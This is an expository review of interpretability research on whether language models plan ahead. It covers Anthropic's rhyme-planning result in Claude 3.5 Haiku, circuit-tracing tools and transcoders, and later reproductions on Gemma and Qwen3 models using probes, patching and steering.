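# Independent reproductions of planning findings in neural networks

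## The rhyme-planning result in Claude 3.5 Haiku and what reproducing it would mean

In research on neural networks, planning usually means that a network internally represents a later output and uses that representation to decide what to produce before then. Language models would not obviously do this, since they write one word or word fragment at a time and are trained largely to predict the next one. In 2024 and 2025, though, researchers reported signs of planning in three different kinds of network. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, appeared to pick a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. The chess network Leela appeared to represent its own later moves, and a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban appeared to carry a plan of its actions. Other researchers have since tried to reproduce these results on other networks, with other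 tools, or both.

The best-known evidence for rhyme planning comes from one couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most likely continuation at every step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Claude 3.5 Haiku could have reached "rabbit" by improvising or by planning. If it improvised, it wrote "His hunger was like a starving" with no ending in view, and only then looked for a word that rhymes with "grab it" and makes sense after "starving". "Rabbit" would be easy to find at that point, because the couplet already mentions a carrot and hunger. If it planned, "rabbit" was a candidate before the second line began, and the model built the line to arrive at it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin,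 2026) distinguishes the two by whether the model commits to a candidate beforehand or chooses the word only when it has to write it. The couplet reads the same either way, so the text alone cannot show which happened.

### Inside the model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special characters. The line break between the two lines of the couplet is also a token. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector known as the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the result of its computation to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

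Each layer has a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on one token position at a time, and an attention part, which moves information between positions. The attention part consists of several attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens. Information about the sound of "grab it" can therefore reach the second line only through attention heads.

The two positions that matter most in the couplet are the last word position, which is the token "it" that sets the rhyme, and the newline position, which is the line break after it. At the newline, the model has processed the whole first line but written none of the second. If the vector there already encodes "rabbit" and the model later uses that information, then the model has committed early to its rhyme word.

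Reading such a vector directly is hard because single neurons tend to serve many unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), an auxiliary network that imitates the model's MLP layers using units called features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The team used it to build attribution graphs, which map how the features active on a single prompt contribute to one another and to the output.

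### What the experiments found

Lindsey and colleagues found that features for candidate rhymes were active at the newline, before the model wrote the second line. In their graph, features active on "it" fed into features for the rhyming sound, which fed into features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then contributed to other features, at the end of the second line, that push the model to output "rabbit". The researchers had expected improvisation, with rhyme features and meaning features converging on "rabbit" at the end of the line.

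An attribution graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so the team treated it as a hypothesis and intervened in the model itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature found in a different poem. They repeated this at one token position after another and recorded the probability of a different final word. The intervention had an effect only at the newline.

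Other tests found that the "rabbit" features at the newline also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features that are active before comparisons ("like a ..."). When the team suppressed "rabbit", both the middle and the end of the line changed. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of the resulting lines, "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer contains a comparison because "habit" does not need one.

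Finally, the team went beyond the carrot example and tested a random sample of 25 poems. They injected "rabbit" or "green" and let the model write the whole line afresh. In 70% of cases the line ended in the injected word. One poem opened with a silver moon and its gentle light, and the model's own second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the successes shown for "rabbit" ends in "hare" instead, so it is a little unclear how strictly the team counted.

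The 70% is impressive, given that hardly any of these lines would have ended in "green" by chance. But it measures how well the model follows an ending that someone else has inserted. The figure for endings the model sets up itself is lower, as the team found planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the CLT may have lacked features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan, but the published results don't show which explanation is right.

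Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the paper presents the successes. They call these "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. Their open questions include whether the same mechanisms occur in other models and how they change with model size.

### What outsiders could not check

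Anthropic has published neither the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku nor the CLT. While the model was on sale, customers could ask it for couplets but could not see or change its residual stream. Requests to the model have failed on Anthropic's own platforms since 19 February 2026, according to the company's *Model deprecations* page. Anthropic acknowledges there that retiring models deprives researchers of access for ongoing and comparative studies. It has also committed to preserving the weights, so it could still repeat the experiment, but nobody else can.

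Jacopin also points out that the poem experiments are reported without baseline probabilities or the strength at which features were suppressed or injected. The companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, gives only a general idea of the strengths used. In it, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe their choice as "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". To change an output, they often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value because setting it to zero was not enough, and they often injected features at well above their typical activation. If a small intervention changes the rhyme, that suggests the model normally relies on that feature, whereas a large one might change the rhyme for other reasons.

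Ameisen and colleagues also explain that their procedure nearly guarantees some of the agreement between graph and intervention. It holds the attention patterns fixed, so the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost bound to match the graph. Disagreement is more likely over the longer chain, from a feature through others to the output words. For the couplet, the changed line endings are therefore much better evidence than any changes in the features along the way.

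To help others replicate the method, the team shared guidance on building a CLT, details of how they prune the graphs, and the code for their viewing interface. They estimated that training a CLT would take roughly 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for an open model of 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one of 9 billion. Others can therefore use the method on open models if they have enough computing power, but Maar and colleagues write that the original findings "cannot be independently reproduced", because the model is proprietary and the technique is so complex.

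### Simpler instruments

Most later studies do not train their own CLT. They rely on three older techniques, each of which can be explained using the couplet.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from the residual stream. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) use the simplest kind, softmax(Wh + b), which multiplies the residual stream vector h by a learned matrix W, adds a learned offset b and converts the result into a probability for each word. They record the vector at the newline after the first line of 1,000 couplets, train the probe to predict the rhyme word that the model went on to write, and test it on 200 other couplets. If such a probe could predict "rabbit" from the newline after "grab it", the vector there would contain information about the ending.

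A successful probe can be weak evidence of planning, because the model may not use the information the probe finds. An attention head may copy the sound of "it" to the newline without anything later using the copy. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, although counting in twos requires no plan.

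Activation patching tests whether the model uses rhyme information at the newline. The researcher runs the model on two first lines, say the carrot line and another that ends in "fright", and saves the newline vector from the second run. The researcher then runs the model on the carrot line again, replaces the newline vector with the saved one, and lets the model continue. If the new line ends in "night" instead of "rabbit", the model was using rhyme information at that position. The drawback is that a patch carries over every difference between the two vectors, which may include the idea of fear as well as the rhyme.

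Steering adds to the vector instead of overwriting it. Maar and colleagues average the vectors at one position over many lines that share a rhyme, do the same for lines with a different rhyme, and subtract one average from the other. This largely cancels out differences in topic and leaves a direction v for the rhyme. They add a multiple of v to the residual stream at a single token, so the vector h there becomes h + m·v, with m set to 1.5. The experimenter has to choose m, which is awkward, and the Haiku experiment involved the same choice. Suppressing "rabbit" and injecting "green" was also a form of steering, with directions from a CLT.

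### Four claims in one result

The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes combines several claims that could be true or false separately. Jacopin identifies three in the newline experiment. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning adds a fourth, about the words between the newline and the rhyme.

The most modest claim is that the intervention works at only one position. This was true of Haiku, but it could also be true of a model that improvises. If the only effective position were the last token before the rhyme, just after "starving", an injection there would act almost directly on the next word, and the model would not need to have committed to a rhyme earlier. Jacopin therefore regards a single effective position, on its own, as compatible with improvisation.

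It is therefore important to change the vector at the newline. In the carrot couplet, six words separate the newline from the rhyme, so an effect has to persist while the model writes all six. Changing the vector at "it", the last word of the first line, may well change the rhyme too, but this could happen either because the model holds a plan there or merely because its attention heads attend to "it" once the rhyme is due. The newline has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information that takes effect from there must have been moved there first.

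A further claim is that the model plans particular words at the newline. Lindsey and colleagues found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" there in Haiku, which they take as a sign that the model considers alternatives and does more than predict its own output. A weaker possibility is that the newline encodes only the sound the line should end on, and the model chooses the word later. Experiments that shift a line from one rhyme family to another cannot by themselves distinguish these two possibilities.

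The last claim is that the plan shapes the words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen include this in their definition of planning, which has two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a specific word or concept more than one token later. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context in which that word fits. They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing the representation may stop it from naming the city. But "is" would come next in any case, so this would be forward planning without backward planning. A model could write a poem the same way, choosing the rhyme early without that choice affecting the rest of the line. In the carrot couplet, the evidence against this is the word "like" and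 the lines whose structure changed when the team changed the planned word.

### Kinds of reproduction

People use "reproduce" to mean quite different things. The strictest is a re-run, in which different researchers apply the same procedure to the same network. A re-run can expose a coding error, a lucky sample or a figure that depends on an unreported setting. It provides no evidence about other models. Only Anthropic can do a re-run on Claude 3.5 Haiku or try a different method on that model. Trying a different method would be a good way to find out whether the CLT had missed something in the other half of the poems.

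Outsiders can apply the method to another network. Hanna and Ameisen do roughly this with the Qwen3 family of open models, although they use transcoders that each imitate a single MLP layer rather than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Jacopin uses open CLTs on four small models, but finds features by checking which words each one promotes, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced them back from a finished line. He calls the work a stress test rather than a faithful reproduction. If a study like this succeeds, the mechanism is not unique to Haiku. A failure is hard to interpret because the new model may not plan, it may be too small to rhyme reliably, or its transcoder may lack the features that would show the plan.

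Maar and colleagues, who use steering, and Ma and Rui, who use probes and patching, change both the network and the method, which is a still looser test. Agreement is nevertheless informative, because a quirk of CLTs could not produce the same pattern in a study that doesn't use them. These methods also make it practical to test many models, and on enough poems to quantify the effect. But neither study can show whether the original measurements were right. Finding no effect at the newline in another model would not change how plausible the report about Haiku is, while finding a strong one would make the report more plausible without confirming its figures.

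It also matters who attempts the reproduction. Researchers with ties to the original team are likely to share its code and its assumptions about what counts as a planning feature. They may also have a stake in the outcome and be able to choose which results to publish. But they know unpublished details, such as which steering strengths tend to work, and this can make their attempt a fairer test of the method. Researchers with no ties to the team may fail because they lack these details, but if they succeed, they show that the published description was enough to reproduce the result.

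The rhyme studies vary a good deal in how closely their researchers are tied to the original team. Michael Hanna did the Qwen3 study in the Anthropic Fellows Program, using the circuit-finding algorithm from *Circuit Tracing*. His co-author, Emmanuel Ameisen, works at Anthropic and co-wrote the original paper. Maar and colleagues, at two European universities and Google DeepMind, have weaker ties, but the name Callum McDougall appears on both their paper and the original, and Lindsey and colleagues thank another of Maar's co-authors, Neel Nanda, as an early reader. Ma and Rui, at Stanford University, list no connection to the team, and neither does Jacopin, who works at a French company called Cosmic AI. Close ties don't necessarily bias a result toward the original finding. Hanna and Ameisen, who have the closest ties, report that even large Qwen3 models seldom plan far ahead when they complete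 couplets.

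## Open tools for tracing circuits

Circuit tracing produced the graph linking "grab it" to "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit is a set of connected features leading from the input to a particular output. Since May 2025, free software has let anyone trace circuits in a few open models. Its limits explain much about how people have studied rhyme planning since.

### From a prompt to a circuit

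Circuit tracing is a way to find out how a model reaches an answer. For example, a model that completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may have identified the state first, or it may simply associate Dallas with Austin.

It begins with a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, a vector h:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

predicted MLP output = W_dec z + b_dec

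The first line turns h into z, a much longer list with one number for each feature, often at least 32 times as long as h. The function f sets negative numbers to zero, and in some versions small positive ones too, so only a few features are active on any token. In the second line, each active feature contributes its direction, a column of W_dec, in proportion to its activation. Researchers train the matrices W and the offsets b on a large amount of text, rewarding accurate predictions and penalising large numbers of active features.

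Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers. A transcoder is trained to approximate an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer in the analysis. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool, reconstruct the vector they receive, so they can show what a model represents at one point.

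A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one MLP only. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), features read from one layer but contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer 3, for instance, adds up contributions from features in layers 1, 2 and 3, each with its own decoder matrix:

predicted output of MLP 3 = W_1→3 z_1 + W_2→3 z_2 + W_3→3 z_3

This shortens the circuits, because models often repeat and strengthen the same information over several layers. For an analogy that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then names Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features with per-layer transcoders, whereas the CLT collapsed them into features in the first layer. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other. If the model really does this, the simpler CLT graph is misleading because it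 leaves this out.

The next step is to replace the MLPs with the transcoders, which are imperfect substitutes. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer test model, its most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. Tracing therefore adds back whatever the transcoders got wrong on the prompt under study. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence later features but are themselves unexplained. The software also freezes the attention patterns (how much each head draws on each earlier token) and the factors that normalise the size of the vectors, holding both at their values from the model's real run.

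With those parts frozen, the direct connections between features become linear, so doubling a feature's activation doubles its direct effect on the next. For per-layer transcoders, the direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is:

effect of s on t = z_s × (e_t · J d_s)

Here z_s is the activation of s, d_s is the direction that s adds to the residual stream, and e_t is the direction that t responds to. The matrix J describes how the frozen parts of the model carry a vector from one layer and token position to another. For a CLT, the calculation sums over all the layers that s writes to before t. A single backward pass from t gives the effects of all earlier features on t.

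Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the software prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of each effect and scales the effects arriving at each node to add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, A² covers routes of two steps, A³ covers routes of three, and the sum A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I covers routes of every length. The software then keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, pruning typically removed about nine in ten nodes and reduced the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

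People do most of the labelling by hand. They read the texts on which a feature is most active, look at which tokens it makes more likely, and group features that seem to have the same role, such as representing Texas. The labels can be wrong even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Finally, people test the graph by intervening on the labelled features, as in the couplet experiments.

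### What frozen attention hides

Because attention is frozen, a graph can show what information the heads moved between tokens, but not why they attended to those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Models continue with "Sally" because certain heads attend to the token that followed "Aunt" earlier. Haiku's graph for this prompt contains only a link from the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally", so it doesn't show why the heads attended to that token. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended led back to features marking the correct option, but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the answer.

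For a couplet, a graph may show that information about "it" reached the newline, but it can't show why an attention head moved that information there. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, now partly solves this problem for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. In its graphs of that model, interpretable features also replace the attention layers, so users can see which pairs of features cause one position to attend to another.

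### What outsiders can use

The main tool is circuit-tracer, a software library that computes graphs, displays them and lets users intervene on features. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in the company's Fellows program, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey from the original team. Anthropic supported the project, and the group Decode Research connected the library to Neuronpedia. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) write in *circuit-tracer* that no public implementation of the algorithm existed when they built theirs. The research organisation EleutherAI has since released another.

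On Neuronpedia, users can enter a prompt and get a graph within seconds, without writing code. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) reported almost 5,000 graphs within about two weeks of the launch. Another language model supplies provisional labels for the features. At first the site could trace only Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. In August 2025 it added Alibaba's Qwen3 4B and the ability to steer features in Gemma (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). Prompts were limited to 64 tokens, enough for a couplet.

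The library is useful only for models that have transcoders. Hanna and Piotrowski trained most of the early sets themselves, but took the per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a much larger collection, Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 family. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes transcoders for every layer of five models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and CLTs only for the two smallest. Neuronpedia has since added Gemma 3 to its tracing tool, and a new version of the library lets users connect other models.

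The table combines the sets for Gemma 3 with those on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, from which users can download the library.

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | 524,000 features |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes, for five sizes | None listed |
| Gemma 3, 270M and 1B | 16,000 or 256,000 features per layer | Widths of 256,000 and 512,000 |
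| Gemma 3, 4B to 27B | 16,000 or 256,000 features per layer | None listed |
| GPT-OSS 20B | None listed | Yes |

The larger Gemma 2 CLT has about 98,000 features per layer, according to Hanna and Piotrowski's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders* page. It has 2.5 million features in total, a twelfth as many as the 30-million-feature CLT used for the Haiku results.

### Testing the tools on known answers

The interpretability company Goodfire tried circuit tracing on a mechanism that other researchers had already worked out, because a graph of an unfamiliar behaviour is hard to check when nobody knows what it should contain. In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons that together make years after the starting year more likely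 and earlier years less likely.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a fairly independent test. The company trained its own CLT with 589,824 features and wrote its own code to build and prune the graphs, but displayed them with Anthropic's software. It built one graph, for the 1711 sentence, and selected the features that most influenced the top predicted years. It then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and measured which years each of these features promoted.

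The graph recovered relevant features without the laborious experiments of the 2023 study. Information flowed from the end of "1711" to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. One feature promoted years after about 15 and suppressed earlier ones. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the largest number in a sequence, including sequences of prices and percentages. Another feature had a similar effect, but only for starting years between 6 and 14.

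Other features fitted the known mechanism less well and did not amount to the simple comparison described in the 2023 study. The one that contributed most to the prediction "18" promoted late years almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active in phrases like "pros and cons", seemingly because it represents opposites in general.

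Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might filter out some of the distracting features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also point to the training objective in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), a joint post from five organisations including Goodfire and Anthropic. The objective rewards sparsity, so a transcoder may represent one general rule as many narrow special cases. They see signs of this with rhymes too. To rhyme with "bent", models appear to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. The post leaves open whether the models really work this way or whether the transcoders have split up something simpler.

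Goodfire's result is stronger evidence that circuit tracing finds relevant features than that it recovers the exact algorithm. It is also a limited test of planning, because Goodfire examined features only at the final token, whereas the claim about Haiku depends on a feature at one position affecting words several positions later.

Hanna and colleagues tested whether findings from Haiku also appear in Gemma 2 2B. On the Dallas prompt, their graph contained Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features by multiplying them by −4 and injected California features at ten times their original strength, the most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A graph from the joint post also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both routes.

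Their other example was "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", the start of a Spanish sentence about the sport Jordan plays. The graph had separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values, the model continued in English. Both examples are decent reproductions on a different and much weaker model. However, members of the original team co-wrote the paper, the interventions were large, and neither example involves planning.

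The advantage of CLTs has held up better across groups. Ameisen and colleagues measured a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to input tokens rather than error nodes. The score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also found that CLTs did better on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but described per-layer transcoders as not dramatically worse. McDougall and colleagues needed fewer features to explain the same share of a prediction when they used a CLT on Gemma 3 1B.

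### Compute, dictionary width and model size

Tracing itself requires only modest hardware. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics card with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B, for which Google's free Colab service is enough, and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. Their paper covers models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open software.

Training the transcoders is the most resource-intensive step, especially for CLTs. Each feature needs a separate decoder for every later layer, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the decoder parameters. Saving the activations of Llama 3.2 1B over a billion tokens would take more than 130 terabytes, according to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, though researchers can avoid this by processing the text in smaller batches. These requirements help explain why open CLTs exist mainly for models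 of 2 billion parameters or fewer.

A plan can be hard to find if the dictionary's width, the number of features available, is too small or too large. If a narrow dictionary lacks a feature for the planned word, the plan ends up in the error nodes. A wide dictionary can split a word into many features, each active in different contexts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku twelve prompts that it completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve, and features became more specific as the CLT grew. A search for one planned-word feature could therefore miss a plan that the model has.

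Later researchers had to choose which of these limits to accept. Per-layer transcoders can be used to study larger models, while CLTs mostly limit a study to small ones. Probes, patching and steering work without a transcoder, but researchers need a hypothesis about where to look. For rhymes, that hypothesis came from the Haiku graphs.

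## Qwen3 models completing couplets, studied with transcoder circuits

Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to learn how planning changes as models grow. They used per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features for each layer. They left a sixth model, with 32 billion parameters, out of the circuit tracing because they had no transcoders for it. An earlier 2025 version of the work, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, has the same main findings.

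This study follows the method Lindsey and colleagues used on Haiku more closely than any other rhyme study. It came out of Anthropic's Fellows program, and Ameisen, who worked on the original, is a co-author. The results only partly match the original. The larger Qwen3 models plan when the planned word is two words ahead. In couplets, they carry the rhyme over from the first line but do little to build the second line toward it.

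### Why a successful probe is not enough

Latent planning is planning that the model never writes down. Hanna and Ameisen recognise it only where the same internal representation causes the model both to produce a word or concept at least two tokens later (forward planning) and to write fitting text that leads up to it (backward planning).

Earlier studies often used a much weaker standard for planning. Dong and colleagues (2025), for example, had models write stories and counted it as planning if a probe could predict something about the story from activations on the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen repeated a version of this experiment and added an intervention. They took opening sentences from TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and asked each model for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They used a probe to predict, from activations on the last token of the prompt,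 which of four common animals the model would name. On Llama 3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probe scored 0.6 to 0.7 out of a possible 1 in almost every layer. It did nearly as well on two of the Qwen3 models.

Then they replaced the activations at that last token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the information found by the probe determined the choice, the second animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tried this on, and most of the time the original animal stayed. So the choice mostly didn't depend on what the probe read at the last token, though it may partly depend on earlier tokens, which the swap left unchanged.

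Backward planning also seems to be missing. One model introduced "a small, curious fox", but the rest of the sentence would fit many other animals.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen began with a much easier task than poetry. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because the word after that is "accountant". Nothing else in the sentence so far gives a reason to prefer "an" to "a". They collected 458 such descriptions of occupations and objects, 105 of which call for "an", and put one completed example before each.

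They measured recall, the share of cases calling for a given article in which the model produced it. Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a", but the two smallest achieved this by always writing "a". Recall for "an" rose through the 4B and 8B models and passed 0.8 only at 14B.

When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, even the small models often produced the intended noun, so their failures weren't simply due to being unable to work out the noun. This is clearer in a companion task, where models complete sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and the verb depends on the answer. The small models got the subtraction right but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

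In the 14B model's graph for the accountant sentence, features related to accounting are active on "is", before the article. They feed into features that promote the word "accountant", which feed into features that promote "an". To test this on the whole dataset, Hanna and Ameisen identified planning features automatically, selecting those active on "is" that either promote the planned noun (or its beginning) or have that noun in at least five of their ten most strongly activating texts.

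They set these features to zero in the examples a model had got right, and multiplied them by five in the examples it had got wrong. When the correct article was "an", zeroing made it less likely and multiplying made it much more likely. When the correct article was "a", neither intervention made much difference, which fits with "a" being the model's default. Multiplying randomly chosen features by five didn't help, so the improvement wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

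The boost also worked on the 4B and 8B models. Those models had many planning features active when they got "an" right and far fewer when they got it wrong. Their failures therefore seem to come at least partly from not activating a mechanism they already have. The two smallest models rarely activated such features.

These results might instead arise because the direction that the accountant features add to the residual stream overlaps with the direction for the output "an". If something else in the model promoted both articles, this overlap would favor "an" without any intermediate step. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. Zeroing the planning features then did less damage, and multiplying them by five hurt as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must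 therefore have passed through other features, such as the ones that promote "an".

They also boosted the planning features in the middle of unrelated stories. The models often produced the planned noun, but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. This is further evidence against the features directly promoting the article, but it also suggests that the models prepare for the noun only where the sentence already calls for an article.

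Another objection is that a model might treat "an accountant" as one long word and so not be planning at all. Hanna and Ameisen answer that models also plan in "there is 1 dog", where they are unlikely to treat "is 1" as a single unit. Either case would be hard to call long-range planning, though, because only one word separates the representation from its target.

The mechanism did not carry over well to Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender. Recall of the feminine "la" never exceeded 0.6, and few planning features were active. A small test in Chinese went better. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the noun determines which one is used. Using ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another. The measure word changed to the expected one in about 20% of cases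 in the weakest model and 52% in the best. Direct effects alone produced the expected change around half as often, so they may account for more of the result here than in English.

### How the models find a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 32B write 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics, such as first love and weather. Using new lines avoided poems that the models might have memorised. They then gave each line to each model and asked for the next one, always taking the most likely token.

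Two lines counted as rhyming if, according to a pronouncing dictionary, their last words shared a vowel and final consonants. Qwen3 14B rhymed in about 60% of couplets, and the smaller models rhymed less often. Including pairs that shared only the vowel, such as "craze" and "page", raised the 14B model's rate to about 80%. Given the first line "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the 14B model ended its line with "tender fruit", the 8B model with "undo", which shares only the vowel, and the 0.6B model with "sing".

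To find out where the rhymes came from, they took up to 100 successfully rhymed couplets per model and traced back from the rhyming word. In one of them, the first line was "Fury burns where calm once stayed" and Qwen3 14B replied "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The larger models shared a recognisable circuit:

1. The model starts the second line with little sign of planning.
2. Partway through, features activate that are typical of the last few tokens before a line break. Hanna and Ameisen call them "near end of line" features.
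3. These cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where "end of line" features are active.
4. The heads bring information about the sound "-ayed" into the second line, where it activates rhyme features that eventually promote "laid".
5. After the rhyme, end-of-line features activate again and the line stops.

An attribution graph holds attention fixed, so it can't establish the third step. Hanna and Ameisen tested that step by intervening on the features and letting attention change. In one run they multiplied the end-of-line features on the first line by −5, and in another they did the same to the near-end-of-line features in the second line. After either intervention, every model except the smallest rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets that all the models had previously rhymed correctly. The lines remained fluent, so the interventions hadn't simply broken the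 models.

The researchers also identified the five attention heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when they suppressed the near-end-of-line features. Redirecting only those heads away from the end of the first line also reduced rhyming, though by less. When they boosted the near-end-of-line features at the start of the second line, the rhyme arrived more than two tokens early. Some lines rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

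This circuit's timing looks more like improvisation than like the Haiku result. Haiku had features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the second line began. The Qwen3 circuit carries over a sound rather than a word, usually not until the second line is nearly finished.

### Changing the rhyme

The rhyme features on the first line were nevertheless the best candidates for a plan, so Hanna and Ameisen steered with them. These features were hard to find because Qwen3 tends to split a rhyme across separate features. For "-ayed", it may have one feature for the vowel and another for the final "d". Hanna and Ameisen searched for features whose ten most strongly activating tokens were short and varied, with at least seven sharing an initial vowel or a final consonant. They judged that most of the features this rule found were relevant to rhyme, but that it missed a fair number of others.

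For each couplet, the researchers multiplied the original rhyme features by −3. They then took the rhyme features from a random couplet with a different rhyme, multiplied them by 7 and added them at the end of the original first line. They found both multipliers by trial and error. The larger models then ended the second line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% when counting matching vowels as rhymes.

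Hanna and Ameisen compare the 40% with the 14B model's normal rhyming rate of 60%, which makes the steering look fairly effective. The comparison is a little generous because the 60% covers all the couplets, whereas they steered only those that the model had already rhymed correctly. But missing features may have made the 40% lower than it would otherwise have been.

The comparison with Haiku depends on which position they steered. They describe it only as the end of the first line, but it was very probably the last word. Their appendix locates the end-of-line features on that word, and the circuit places the rhyme features there too. Their prompt also contains only the first line and asks for the next, so Qwen3 writes the second line as a reply, whereas Haiku's second line continued after a line break. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether Qwen3 holds a plan at the newline position.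 Ma and Rui tested that and found almost no effect in any Qwen3 model up to 32B.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the larger models do forward planning, because a representation on the first line causes a particular rhyme many tokens later. This follows from their definition, which allows the planned thing to be a concept. But the features represent the sound of a word the model has just processed. A model that chose its rhyming word at the last moment would need the same information, and steering those features would change the rhyme in the same way. The result therefore identifies the source of the rhyme but not when the model chooses the word.

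Backward planning is the harder condition to test, because a line can change without leading up to the new rhyme any better. Steering changed the middle of the line as well as the end. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged from the original earlier than randomly sampled unsteered lines did, but in the two smallest models they diverged no earlier.

To test whether the model had written the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line. They then had the model complete each one while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the original line ended in "laid" and the new rhyme was "-ight", for example, a model that had planned for the rhyme should produce a word like "night" more often at the end of the steered line than at the end of the original. But the models produced the new rhyme about equally often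 from either line.

They also gave the models the steered lines without any steering. The models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, as one would expect if they fetch the rhyme from the first line late on. The figure for the original lines was almost 100%, but only because the sample consisted of couplets the model had rhymed successfully.

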